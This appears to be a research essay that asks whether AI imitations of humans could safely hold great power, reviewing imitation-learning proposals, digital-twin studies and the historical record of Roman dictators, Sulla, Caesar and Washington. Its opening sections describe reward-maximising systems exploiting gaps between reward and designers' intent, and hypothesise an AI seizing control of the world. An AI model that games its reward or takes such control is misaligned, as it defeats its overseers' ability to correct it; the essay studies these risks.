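# The historical record of rulers who gave up or abused concentrated power, and what it shows about human imitations

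## What the historical record is being asked to show

A human imitation is an AI system that acts as a particular human would in the same situation. Some researchers have proposed building such systems instead of machines that pursue their own goals, and at least one version of the proposal would give the imitations enough authority to police everyone else's AI development. If an imitation did exactly what the chosen person would have done, would it be safe to give it that much power?

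The answer then depends on the person, and on what people generally do in such a position. Many people in history have held extraordinary power, meaning authority well beyond that of an ordinary office, with few people able to overrule them. Some gave it up. In the Roman tradition, Cincinnatus went back to his farm, and George Washington stepped down twice, first as commander of the army and later as president. Many others held on until someone or something stopped them. Counting the cases gives a rough idea of what to expect from a human with great power, and perhaps from a faithful copy of one, though extending the conclusion to a copy needs a separate argument.

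### The proposal to imitate humans

Imitations could take different forms. A learned predictor is a program that uses records of what a person did in various circumstances to predict what they would probably do next. Its accuracy depends on those records, and it may go wrong in situations unlike any of them. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as the brain would. Because it would reproduce the mechanisms behind the person's behaviour, it ought to respond to a new situation much as the person would.

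The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* sketches the predictor version. The designers put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and record what they type in response. An algorithm learns the group's policy, the rule that maps everything they have seen so far to their next action. Once the designers are satisfied with the policy, they freeze it and run a great many copies, each much faster than a human thinks. The hope is that the copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI, either by achieving global coordination or by becoming a "singleton", a single agent with decisive authority over the world.

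The argument for having a machine imitate people, rather than work out what they value and pursue it, is that small errors are less dangerous in an imitator. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if the reward departs from what the designers want, even rarely, the resulting behaviour can be very bad. A strong optimiser tends to find exactly the cases where the two differ. An imitator does not try to maximise a reward. The defence offered in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?* is that a slightly wrong model of a human is still roughly human, whereas complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in the model.

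There is also a theorem about imitators that start out ignorant and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers events that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, and proves an upper bound on their probability when the imitator acts instead. It also shows that the imitator's requests for help quickly become rare. The bound is relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator, once in charge of a country, would probably have cancelled the next election, the theorem gives no protection against the imitator cancelling it.

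*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) draws on history to defend imitation. It observes that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did so would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one. This argument is about extinction, but a ruler can do catastrophic harm to millions of people without coming close to causing it. No human has had a realistic opportunity to take total control either, so the fact that nobody has done so is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

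### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built a faithful imitation of a person, though language models come closest. They start as pure predictors, mostly of human-written text, and developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictor. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models this way in their paper on reinforcement learning. The resulting model does not resemble any one person, and after reinforcement learning it no longer straightforwardly imitates people in general.

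*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a single-author preprint about "personality clones", distinguishes fidelity to a target person from generic human-likeness. A chatbot that strangers mistake for a human is human-like without being faithful to a particular person. The conduct of rulers in general would be a natural guide to how an imitation of a typical human would handle power, but it is only a starting point for an imitation of a named individual, where whatever is known about that person should change the estimate, possibly by a lot.

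Researchers measure fidelity to a target with "digital twins" of survey respondents. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin as a model that draws on one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would, but concedes that every twin is a "lossy representation". The most encouraging figures come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised text uses Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave them surveys, and then asked the model to answer further questions as each person. On items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the twins matched their humans 72.8% of the time. The humans, asked again two weeks later, matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time,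 and always picking the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. The twins therefore covered about two thirds of the distance between always picking the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves.

The twins did worse when money was involved. The participants also played five economic games with real stakes, including the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins missed their humans' choices by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from guessing the group average for everybody. When the participants repeated the games, their own choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values turn into behaviour when incentives change.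 Dividing small sums in an online study is very different from controlling an army and a treasury. Still, this seems to be the twin result most relevant to power, since a future ruler's professed values are easy to collect.

Other tests are less favourable. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 pre-registered studies covering 164 outcomes, with twins that drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across people, the correlation between human and twin averaged about 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on the study's accuracy measure, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. These results do not contradict those of Park and colleagues, because the two studies use different source material and define success differently. Park and colleagues checked for the same failure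 and found that their richest twins agreed with the actual person more often than with a generic simulation (73% against 64%).

Models may also be worse at imitating unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait. With people at the extremes, they often drifted towards the middle of the scale, or did well at one end and badly at the other. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may do better. But people who reach supreme power are probably not average, so errors at the extremes would matter when a model imitates a ruler.

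It is also unclear how far success in one domain carries over to another. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports results that hold for new respondents and new products within a pricing task, and explicitly limits its claims to that. Ruling a country is very far outside the data available on nearly anyone a laboratory might choose to imitate.

Emulation would avoid some of this, if it existed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the work into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and then running the resulting model in some kind of body. Non-surgical brain scans cannot resolve individual neurons, so they lack the necessary detail. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades, but not the next few years. Its writer, who has also written a 175-page study of the subject,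 took it up mainly in the hope of making AI safer, and is now less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is moving. The mouse cortex model in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million neurons, about a seventh of the 70 million that Asimov Press gives for a whole mouse brain. The team built it from general databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy any individual mouse. A Stanford group now plans a digital twin of the human brain using five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports open questions about its feasibility and use.

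For now, then, nobody can put an imitation in office and watch what happens. The available evidence is about the humans.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, in which some outcome occurred. It is used as a starting estimate for a new case. If a woman has lent out twenty books and got fourteen back, her base rate for returned books is 70%, and that would be a reasonable starting estimate if a stranger asked to borrow one.

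Now a colleague asks for a novel. Of the six books she has lent to colleagues, five came back, but of the nine novels she has lent to anyone, only four did. The new loan belongs to both groups, which suggest opposite predictions. She can't choose between them by arithmetic, so she has to decide what makes people return books. Her memory may also mislead her, because she sees the gap left by a lost book every week and has little reason to remember one that came back promptly. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the outcome filters the cases she sees.

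An elected president in the last year of a final term, a general who had just overthrown a government and a Roman magistrate with six months of emergency authority all held great power, but we have no reason to expect them to give it up equally often. It is also not obvious which of them most resembles a decent, unambitious person whom engineers have copied and put in charge. Most rulers wanted to rule and worked hard to get there, which may make them worse than that person would be. But many also had courts, colleagues or rivals watching them, which may have made them behave better than they would have alone.

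### How to classify the cases

Five outcomes cover what can happen to someone who holds power.

| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Leaves on time | The holder goes when the term or task ends and takes no step towards staying |
| Tries to stay and fails | The holder, or someone acting for the holder, makes an attempt that courts, voters, soldiers or allies defeat |
| Tries to stay and succeeds | The holder remains in power past the date |
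| Removal | Others force the holder out before the term or task ends |
| Death in office | The holder dies before the choice arises, or without ever having given up power |

For a ruler with a constitutional term, the second and third rows together cover evasion attempts, which are concrete steps to stay in office past the term's constitutional end, whether or not they succeed. Success depends mostly on courts and armies, so a failed attempt is about as good evidence of what the ruler wanted as a successful one.

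The outcome records what happened when the ruler was due to leave. A president who abolishes the term limit and falls to a coup six years later therefore belongs in the third row. The coup is a separate fact about external checks, meaning anything outside a ruler's own character that limits the rule. Kings and self-appointed leaders for life are never due to leave, so for them leaving on time can only mean stepping down by choice while still able to rule, and removal can come at any point. A president who dies in the second year of a four-year term is missing data because that president never faced the choice to leave, whereas a dictator who dies at eighty after forty years in power faced it throughout those years.

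Voluntary relinquishment means leaving power despite a realistic chance of keeping it, so leaving on time is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that when staying is possible, a ruler willing to give up power leaves 90% of the time and an ambitious ruler leaves 10% of the time. The willing ruler is then nine times as likely to leave as the ambitious one. But if the army has promised to arrest anyone who overstays, both kinds of ruler leave almost every time, and a departure is almost no evidence of character.

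To judge whether a ruler could have stayed in power, historians have to ask who commanded the troops, whether supporters were urging the ruler to stay, and what had happened to others who tried. They will disagree about some of the answers. A count that excludes rulers who left when they had no chance of staying also has to exclude those who tried to stay when they had no chance. Otherwise, it will make rulers look more grasping than they were.

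Giving up power is also different from using it well. A general who had his opponents shot in his first year and retired in his second, when he could have stayed, would be recorded as having left voluntarily despite the killings. Another ruler might govern mildly for thirty years and never allow anyone a chance to replace him. Each case therefore needs separate judgments of the ruler's exit and conduct in office. Abuse can do harm that no later resignation repairs, while a ruler who will not leave takes away the ordinary means of correcting mistakes, including honest ones.

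## The dictators of the Roman Republic

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was an emergency official. When a crisis was too much for the ordinary magistrates, one of the two consuls (the senior officials elected each year) named a man to deal with it, and everyone expected him to resign once he had. This happened about 85 times between 501 and 202 BC, and nearly all of the dictators did resign. How strongly this record suggests that humans handle great power well depends on how great the power was and whether a dictator who wanted to keep it could have done so.

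### Cincinnatus

The best-known dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. His story comes mainly from Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), a history of Rome written more than four hundred years after the events. In 458 BC, the Aequi, a neighbouring people, surrounded the consul Minucius and his army in their camp. Five horsemen escaped before the camp was completely surrounded and rode to Rome. The other consul seemed unable to handle the emergency, so the Romans agreed to make Cincinnatus dictator. Delegates from the Senate, the council of former magistrates that advised the consuls, found him ploughing or digging a ditch on his small farm across the Tiber. He asked whether all was well and told his wife to bring his toga.

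*How Cincinnatus Saved a Roman Army* (Davis, 1913), an abridged version of Livy, describes the rest of the campaign. Cincinnatus closed the shops, suspended all business and ordered every man of military age to report by sunset with five days' food and twelve stakes. The army reached the enemy at midnight. Each man dug a trench in front of him and planted his stakes in it, and by dawn the army had the besiegers surrounded. Cincinnatus let them leave alive after making them walk under a yoke of three spears to admit defeat. He entered Rome in triumph and resigned on the sixteenth day, although his term was six months.

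According to Livy, Cincinnatus would have resigned even sooner but for the trial of Marcus Volscius, who had given evidence against Cincinnatus's son. The son had then fled into exile. The tribunes, whom the common people (the plebeians) elected to protect them, did not dare to obstruct the trial while Cincinnatus was dictator. Cincinnatus resigned only after Volscius lost and went into exile. So even in the legend, the model of restraint seems to have kept supreme power a little longer than the war required, and a family enemy suffered for it.

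According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator again in 439 BC. A rich plebeian, Spurius Maelius, was supposedly buying the support of the poor to make himself king. When Maelius ignored a summons, Cincinnatus's deputy chased him into a crowd and killed him, and Cincinnatus resigned after 21 days. Parts of this story look like later attempts to explain old names and customs, and the dictator of that year may have been a different member of the same clan.

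Historians usually accept that Cincinnatus existed and was dictator in 458 BC, but they doubt much of the rest of his story. Some think the whole battle is fiction because it too closely resembles later ones, such as the battle in 217 BC in which another dictator rescued another commander called Minucius. In the traditional account, Cincinnatus was poor because a huge fine after his son's case had forced him to sell his estates, but modern historians think later writers invented the fine to make him look more virtuous. Davis warned his readers that Livy often passed on myths of no factual value.

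Cincinnatus became the standard example of someone who gives power back, and admirers of George Washington compared Washington to him. But as the historian Bret Devereaux (2022) explains in *Collections*, an essay on how the dictatorship worked, Roman dictators normally laid down their power. Cincinnatus was exceptional only in how quickly he did it, so we have less reason to credit his character.

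### How the dictatorships ended

Mark B. Wilson's *Dictator* (2021) lists 85 known dictatorships before the battle of Zama in 202 BC, held by 67 men. A 2022 review of the book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* reports that only one of them tried to stay in office beyond the limits of his mandate. The reviewer gives the total as 66 cases, but may be counting dictators rather than terms, since that figure is so close to Wilson's 67 men.

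The offender was probably Lucius Manlius. In 363 BC, the Romans made him dictator so that he would have the authority to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, as a protection against pestilence. He also wanted to fight a war, and began to levy troops against a people called the Hernici. His opponents forced him to resign before he could start the campaign, and prosecuted him the following year. This was a failed attempt to stay in office, although he seems to have wanted a campaign rather than control of the state. Devereaux counts only more serious abuses, and finds that none of the roughly 85 dictatorships ended with the dictator seizing the state or taking part in a major violent insurrection.

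A few other dictatorships ended oddly, for reasons unrelated to a grab for power. In 249 BC, the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher lost a battle, and the Senate told him to name a dictator. He was furious and named his own freedman, a former slave called Claudius Glicia. The outrage forced Glicia out almost immediately. Other men had to resign because of a fault in the auspices, the signs of divine approval that a nomination needed. Manius Valerius resigned in 494 BC after the Senate rejected his plan for a compromise with the plebeians. In Livy's version, he told the senators that he would rather face the coming revolution as a private citizen.

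One dictator before Caesar, Quintus Hortensius, is said to have died in office. According to *Livy, Periochae 11-15*, an ancient summary of one of Livy's lost books, the plebeians withdrew to a hill across the river in 287 BC after long riots over debt, and Hortensius led them back before he died. Since he had no chance to stay in power after his task was done, he is best treated as missing data.

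About a third of the known dictators were appointed for civil or religious tasks, which makes the count less impressive. About a quarter of all the dictators were appointed only to hold an election, usually because both consuls were away at war. Several others performed religious duties, and one enrolled new senators after Hannibal's army had killed a large part of the Senate at Cannae in 216 BC. A man appointed only to preside over a vote had no army to keep him in power, so his departure is almost no evidence of restraint. The military dictators are more informative, but they too worked within an elaborate set of limits.

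### The rules of the office

Rome had no written constitution. Its rules were mostly customs, which historians have to infer from what people did. In Devereaux's reconstruction, the Senate first advised the consuls to name a dictator. The advice was not binding, but the consuls almost always took it. One of them then nominated the dictator, by custom at night. He could choose nearly anyone except himself, and if both consuls were in Rome and disagreed, they drew lots to decide who would choose. An old assembly may then have voted to confirm the dictator's right to command, though there is no known case of it refusing.

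A dictator was nominated for a stated task, most often a military campaign but sometimes an election, a festival or the suppression of unrest. He appointed a deputy, the master of the horse, who lost office when the dictator did. Custom required the dictator to resign once he had finished the task.

Some dictators took the limits of their task seriously. The man who enrolled the new senators in 216 BC declared that he had no authority to remove any of the old ones. Others did more than their original job. According to the review of *Dictator*, someone might give a dictator a second military task, or ask him to hold elections or propose laws after he had finished his war. In both cases, someone other than the dictator decided that he should do more.

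All the other magistrates stayed in office during a dictatorship. They ranked below the dictator, but he needed their cooperation, and they would have had good reason to withdraw it if he announced that he was staying in office. Outside his assigned task, he could not make law by decree and had to put proposals to an assembly. He needed the Senate's approval to draw on the treasury. The tribunes remained outside his authority, and by the third century BC they had considerable power to block public business.

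Voters could also limit a dictator's power. In 217 BC, with Hannibal in Italy, many Romans lost patience with the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus because he was avoiding battle. An assembly passed a law that gave his deputy, the master of the horse, equal power. This turned out to be a serious mistake. Fabius soon had to rescue his deputy, and the Romans suffered the disaster at Cannae after abandoning Fabius's strategy. But the law did work as a check on the dictator, since it took away half his command in the middle of a war.

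It is less clear whether a former dictator had to answer for his acts in office. Most authorities think he did not. But the surviving text of a Roman law on extortion implies that a court could try dictators and their deputies after they left office, and there are stories of prosecutions, including one of Manlius. An ambitious dictator therefore could not have been sure of escaping trial.

### Six months, and how much power

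Many accounts give the office a maximum term of six months. Devereaux agrees, writing that a dictator served for six months or until he had finished his task, whichever came first. Wilson disagrees. According to the review of *Dictator*, he argues that the limit may have applied to the very first dictators but fell out of use because they set the example of resigning as soon as the work was done. Some later dictators stayed longer than six months. Wilson also argues that Sulla, who held the office for years in the first century BC, would not have broken a real rule or put all his acts in doubt by doing so.

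The point about Sulla seems weak, because he took the office under a special law that set no time limit, so whatever rule had bound his predecessors did not apply to him. The long early terms are better evidence, though some of them may not be genuine. The official lists of magistrates contain four "dictator years" between 333 and 301 BC, in which a dictator supposedly governed without consuls, but no other source includes these years.

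The dispute over whether the office had a fixed time limit affects what we can learn from the resignations. If there was a fixed limit, a dictator who tried to stay would have been breaking an obvious rule on a known date, and everyone could have prepared for it. If there wasn't, the dictator had a good deal of say in when the job was finished, and leaving promptly looks more like a choice.

Historians also disagree about how absolute the power was. Ancient writers describe it in alarming terms. Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, wrote that all other magistrates except the tribunes ceased to hold office when a dictator was appointed. Dionysius of Halicarnassus called the dictatorship a kind of tyranny. Livy says the common people were terrified when they saw the first dictator, because no colleague could overrule him and nobody could appeal against his orders. A dictator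 outside the city had 24 attendants carrying rods and axes, twice as many as a consul.

The details of what dictators did fit these descriptions badly. The other magistrates stayed in office while a dictator served. Easton (2010), in *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship, 501-300 B.C.*, departs furthest from them, arguing that the early dictators had only the ordinary authority of a consul and that their purpose was to supplement the consuls. The official lists record 17 dictatorships during the Second Samnite War, which began in 327 BC and lasted 23 years, and Easton finds none in which the dictator clearly outranked the sitting consuls. Wilson argues that the dictator did have superior authority, but only within his task. Devereaux thinks that the early dictators were, if anything, weaker than a modern American president.

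If Easton is right, the early dictatorships hardly qualify as extraordinary power, and most of them should probably be excluded from the sample. On Wilson's view they do qualify, but the power was granted for a narrow purpose. Either way, the ancient descriptions of near-royal authority and the nearly perfect record of resignations don't show that 67 Romans each turned down the chance to be king.

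This mistake is easy to make from the surviving sources. Most of them are very late, and their picture of the office owes a lot to Sulla and Caesar, as Díaz Fernández (2023) observes in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, a review of Wilson's book. Roman writers who had lived through or heard about those two men tended to make the early dictators too powerful, and writers looking for moral examples had reasons to make them too virtuous. Both errors make giving up the office look like a greater sacrifice. By the time Romans began writing history, nobody alive remembered the dictatorship as a military command, and Livy was not certain who the first dictator had been.

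The Roman record is also subject to a selection effect, because we have a run of 85 dictatorships partly because nothing ended it. If a dictator had made himself king in, say, 400 BC, there would have been no later dictatorships to count, and the Republic might have been forgotten. A fairer sample would cover every city that gave its generals emergency powers, including those where it went badly in the first decade. The selection effect probably doesn't overturn the Roman result, since so long a run would have been very unlikely if the rate of seizure were high, but it should make us less confident that the true rate was close to zero.

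### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators. Their wars were now far away and lasted for years, so they relied on commanders whose terms the Senate could extend. When the office returned 120 years later, it shared little with the old one except its name.

The general Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched his army on Rome in 88 BC, after political enemies had taken away his command. He then fought in the East, landed in Italy with his army in 83 BC, and won a civil war. After he took Rome, one consul fled to Sicily and the other died in a siege elsewhere. During one Senate meeting, the senators could hear his soldiers killing six thousand prisoners. On Sulla's instructions, the Senate appointed an interim official whose only proper function was to hold elections. Devereaux recounts that this official instead proposed a law that made Sulla dictator so that he could reform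 the constitution.

Julius Caesar used a similar method in 49 BC, after bringing his army back from Gaul. He held the dictatorship repeatedly while fighting a civil war, and was seldom in Rome. In February 44 BC he became *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as dictator for life.

| | Dictators before 202 BC | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the office | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | An assembly intimidated by Sulla's army | An assembly, on an allied magistrate's proposal |
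| End date | Completion of the task, and perhaps six months at most | None | Repeated renewals, then none |
| Making laws | Needed an assembly's vote | Could decree them | Could decree them |
| Tribunes | Outside his authority | Could not block him | Faced threats of violence |
| Army | Citizen militia under brief command | Troops he had led for more than five years | Troops he had led in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC |
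| How it ended | Resignation, with few exceptions | Resignation | Assassination |

Sulla had thousands of opponents killed, many of them through proscriptions, published lists of people whom anyone could kill. According to the review of *Dictator*, Wilson points out that Sulla carried out the proscriptions as a victorious general, before he formally became dictator, and spent the dictatorship mainly on reforms. This distinction matters less to a history of what people do with power than to a history of the office, since he was the same man with the same army before and after he became dictator.

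Yet Sulla resigned. He had rewritten the constitution, increased the Senate's control, and held an ordinary consulship in 80 BC. He then retired to private life and died in 78 BC. Nothing obvious forced him to leave, since his enemies were dead or scattered and the law set no date for his departure. The law also gave him immunity for everything he had done and might do, which must have made retirement less frightening. Sulla is probably the clearest case of a Roman dictator giving up power voluntarily, because he could have stayed more easily than any of the others.

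Sulla's resignation repaired little. His former lieutenants began dismantling his reforms while he was still alive. He had shown that a general with a loyal army could take Rome and obtain a legal title afterwards, and that precedent lasted.

Caesar never resigned. A group of senators murdered him on 15 March 44 BC, within weeks of his becoming perpetual dictator. Wilson argues that *perpetuus* meant "uninterrupted", so Caesar was claiming the right to keep his powers for as long as he saw fit, and might eventually have passed them to an heir. This is possible, but a ruler who hands power to a successor he chose has not given it back.

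Mark Antony, who had been Caesar's deputy, then had the dictatorship abolished, with death as the penalty for accepting it. When a delegation nevertheless offered it to the emperor Augustus in 22 BC, he refused. Augustus already ruled the empire by other means and did not need a hated title. Because he gave up no power by refusing it, his refusal does not show the restraint that Cincinnatus showed by resigning.

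### Character, custom or institutions

The early dictators may have given up power partly because of their character, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The consul chose them, usually from former consuls with long public careers, and Díaz Fernández emphasises how much the system Wilson describes relied on trust. Someone whose colleagues chose him for his reliability is safer with power than someone who appointed himself. But Roman politicians competed fiercely for commands and glory, and it's hard to believe that the consuls kept out almost every ambitious man for three centuries. Manlius was appointed to hammer in a nail and tried to start a war, and the consul Claudius Pulcher used a nomination to insult the Senate.

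Custom explains more than the six-month limit does. In Wilson's account, as Díaz Fernández presents it, no statute made dictators resign. They did so because their predecessors had and because the whole community expected it. This would explain why many left early, as when a dictator resigned after sixteen days though he could have served six months. Custom also gave an ambitious man a selfish reason to go. Devereaux notes that a dictator who solved the crisis quickly and resigned with some ceremony gained a reputation he could use for the rest of his career, while he had little to gain from staying a few more months.

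Devereaux's own explanation is mainly institutional. He argues that the early dictators lacked the means to overthrow the state even if they wanted to. Their soldiers were citizens who also voted in the assemblies, so a would-be tyrant would have had to persuade them to abolish their own political rights, with only a few months to win their loyalty.

The timing supports him, because long commands came before the new dictatorships. The general Gaius Marius held command continuously from 107 BC to 100 BC. Sulla had commanded troops for three consecutive years when he first marched on Rome, and Caesar had led his army for most of a decade when he marched. Both men took the city by force while holding ordinary Roman commands, not the dictatorship, and acquired the title later to make the result look respectable.

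By Sulla's time, the custom of resigning had also gone unpractised for 120 years, and Roman politicians had become less willing to compromise with one another. With only two cases after the gap, we can't measure how much each change contributed. Still, Sulla and Caesar had to break much older and stronger customs than the dictator's resignation to march on Rome at all, and their loyal armies let them do so without being stopped. Institutions therefore seem to explain most of the early dictators' record, while custom seems to explain why so many of them resigned before their terms ended. We can't tell how much credit their character deserves, because we don't know what they would have done with Sulla's army.

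Sulla and Caesar had similar means of staying in power, but only Sulla gave it up. Devereaux thinks Sulla sincerely believed in the Republic and was trying to save it, while Caesar used the dictatorship to legitimise permanent control. If so, the difference lay in what each man wanted the power for, and this part of their character became visible only when the checks on them had gone. But Sulla was brutal by any standard, and his belief in the Republic did not protect the people he killed on its behalf.

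Modern emergency powers are a natural test of whether the Roman result generalises. The comparison is closer than the word "dictator" suggests, because Devereaux describes the early office as essentially a single executive, which many governments now have all the time. But a modern president or prime minister who declares an emergency often receives the additional powers and may have a large say in extending them. In Rome, a consul could not name himself dictator, and the dictator did not set his own task. A modern leader may also command a professional army and police force, while the dictator had a militia that wanted to go home.

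If early Roman dictators gave up power mainly because of good character, these differences would matter little, since a decent leader would end an emergency on time under either arrangement. If they gave it up mainly because of institutions, we should expect more trouble wherever the same person can declare the emergency, exercise the powers and decide when the danger is over. No dictator before Sulla could do all three, so the early Roman record gives us very little reason to trust someone who can.

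## George Washington's two departures from power

George Washington gave up power twice. In December 1783 he resigned as commander of the Continental Army, which had just won the American colonies their independence from Britain. He could have kept power then only by turning the army against the government it served. In March 1797 he left the presidency after two terms, though he could have kept the office legally by standing for election again, since the Constitution then set no limit on the number of terms.

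### Powers and temptations during the war

For part of the war, Washington had something like a Roman dictator's commission. In December 1776, with the British at the Delaware River and Congress leaving Philadelphia for Baltimore, he asked for more authority. He conceded that people might think such powers too dangerous to entrust to anyone, but wrote that he had "no lust after power". Congress let him raise and officer new regiments, take supplies at a reasonable price from people who would not sell, and arrest anyone who refused its paper money. Selesky, in *Washington's "Dictatorial Powers"*, considers these powers far from dictatorial. Congress criticised Washington fiercely when he ordered people who had accepted British protection to surrender their papers or move behind British lines. It could have revoked the powers early, but they lapsed in June 1777 at the end of their six-month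 term.

A better-known temptation came in May 1782 from Colonel Lewis Nicola. Haggard (2002), in *The Nicola Affair*, went back to Nicola's letters and found that he had not directly offered Washington a crown, contrary to the traditional story. Nicola wanted Congress to settle its debts to the soldiers and give them land in the West, where veterans could set up a separate state with a limited monarchy. He hinted that Washington, having led them to victory, should lead the new state too, perhaps with a milder title than king. Washington replied the same day that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations". His anger seems genuine, but he had turned down only the leadership of a proposed frontier state that Congress would have had to pay for.

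The more serious crisis came in March 1783, in the army's winter quarters near Newburgh, New York, where some 10,000 soldiers were waiting for a peace treaty. Congress had paid the army only sporadically for eight years, often in notes that were almost worthless (Head 2020). It had promised the officers pensions, but its treasury was empty, and they suspected Congress would forget them after the war. On 10 March, an anonymous letter urged them to send Congress an ultimatum. If Congress refused, the army should keep its weapons when peace came or, if the war continued, withdraw to unsettled country and leave the civilians to defend themselves. John Armstrong, the young major who wrote the letter, also told the officers to suspect anyone who advised patience, which probably meant Washington.

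Washington forbade the meeting that Armstrong's friends had called and set another for 15 March, implying that he would stay away. He came anyway and read out a speech. In *George Washington's Newburgh Address, March 15, 1783*, he called the letter's proposals shocking and a "physical impossibility". He asked the officers to trust Congress and promised to do all he properly could to get them justice. In the From the Desk interview *George Washington and the Newburgh Conspiracy*, Head says that the personal appeal mattered more than the logic, because Washington was offering his own reputation as a guarantee of Congress's good intentions. Washington then began reading a congressman's letter, had trouble with the handwriting, and put on his spectacles, remarking that he had gone grey and almost blind in his country's service. After he left, the officers voted their confidence in Congress. They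 eventually received a lump sum instead of pensions, paid in notes that many sold at a steep discount.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Haggard reports that Richard Kohn thought politicians in Congress had stirred up a real mutiny to strengthen the central government, while others think the officers around General Horatio Gates only wanted their pay. Head doubts that there was a conspiracy, or that the officers as a group would have refused to disband. In none of these accounts did the army offer to make Washington ruler, and in some the plotters hoped to replace him.

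### What Washington could have seized in 1783

If Washington had led the angry officers instead of calming them, Congress could hardly have stopped him. In June 1783 it fled to Princeton after unpaid Pennsylvania soldiers surrounded the building where it met. But overthrowing such a weak body would have gained him little. Congress could not levy taxes; that power belonged to the thirteen state governments, which also had their own militias. The states had already declined to give Congress enough money to pay the army, and it's hard to see why they would have given more to a general who had overthrown it. He would have had to collect the money by force, from New Hampshire to Georgia, while a British army still held New York.

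Washington's soldiers might not have followed him if he had tried to seize power. Most of them were enlisted men, and Head points out that they wanted to go home, not campaign for officers' pensions. An ambitious dictator in the early Roman Republic would have faced much the same obstacle.

Washington might still have managed something smaller, such as keeping part of the army together to extort money from Congress and the nearest states, or to secure himself a leading place in whatever government came next. He probably had a good chance of becoming the most powerful man in a collapsing confederation but a poor chance of ruling a united country. He deserves credit for not trying to seize power, but his resignation is only a partial case of giving it up voluntarily, because an attempt would probably have failed.

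By the time Washington resigned, even the smaller chance had mostly gone. Most of the soldiers went home on furlough in June, and Congress discharged them in November. After the British left New York, Washington kept only about 600 men, according to Stewart's *Military & Government in the Formative Years*. On 20 December he asked Congress whether it would prefer his resignation "in writing or at an audience". Three days later he handed back his commission at Annapolis, Maryland, in front of weeping spectators. If he gave up a real opportunity, he did so in March, when he calmed the officers, and in June, when he let the army go home.

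### Why Washington declined a third term

In 1796 Washington had a much better chance of keeping power than he had in 1783, but the power was much more limited. The electors had chosen him unanimously in 1789 and 1792. Another victory would have given him four more years in an office that shared power with an elected Congress and independent courts.

Washington's Farewell Address, published in September 1796, gives age and weariness as his main reasons for leaving. He was 64, and wrote that retirement had become as necessary to him as it would be welcome. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure* (2019) finds little evidence that he thought the Constitution implied a two-term limit, and notes that the address gave no sign that he meant to set one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Term Clause* (2025) also attributes the decision more to his wish to retire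 than to any objection to a third term.

In a letter of April 1788, Washington told the Marquis de Lafayette that he disagreed with Thomas Jefferson about compulsory rotation in office, which could deprive the country of the most capable person in an emergency. He wanted to retire in 1792 and asked James Madison to draft a farewell message, but his advisers persuaded him to stay.

Concern for his reputation probably also influenced Washington. Opposition newspapers attacked him bitterly during his second term and would have continued during a third. In July 1799, when Governor Jonathan Trumbull of Connecticut wanted him to run again, Washington replied that he would not win a single vote from the other party and that people would accuse him of concealed ambition and senility. He died that December, so a third term beginning in 1797 would have ended with his death in office.

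Washington decided to leave partly on principle, though not a principle about term limits. In the Farewell Address, he wrote that "choice and prudence" invited him to leave and that "patriotism does not forbid it". This suggests that he would have felt bound to stay if the country had needed him, and had honestly asked himself whether it did. A ruler who reasons this way has no fixed date for leaving. His departure depends on his own judgment of how serious any emergency is, and many rulers who ask themselves whether they are needed conclude that they are indispensable.

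### The two-term custom

Jefferson argued for a two-term limit on principle, which Washington had not done. When the Vermont legislature asked him to consider a third term, he replied that unless the Constitution or practice set some limit, an office nominally for four years would become one for life, and might then become hereditary. He cited Washington's "sound precedent" and left in 1809. Madison, James Monroe and Andrew Jackson also left after two terms.

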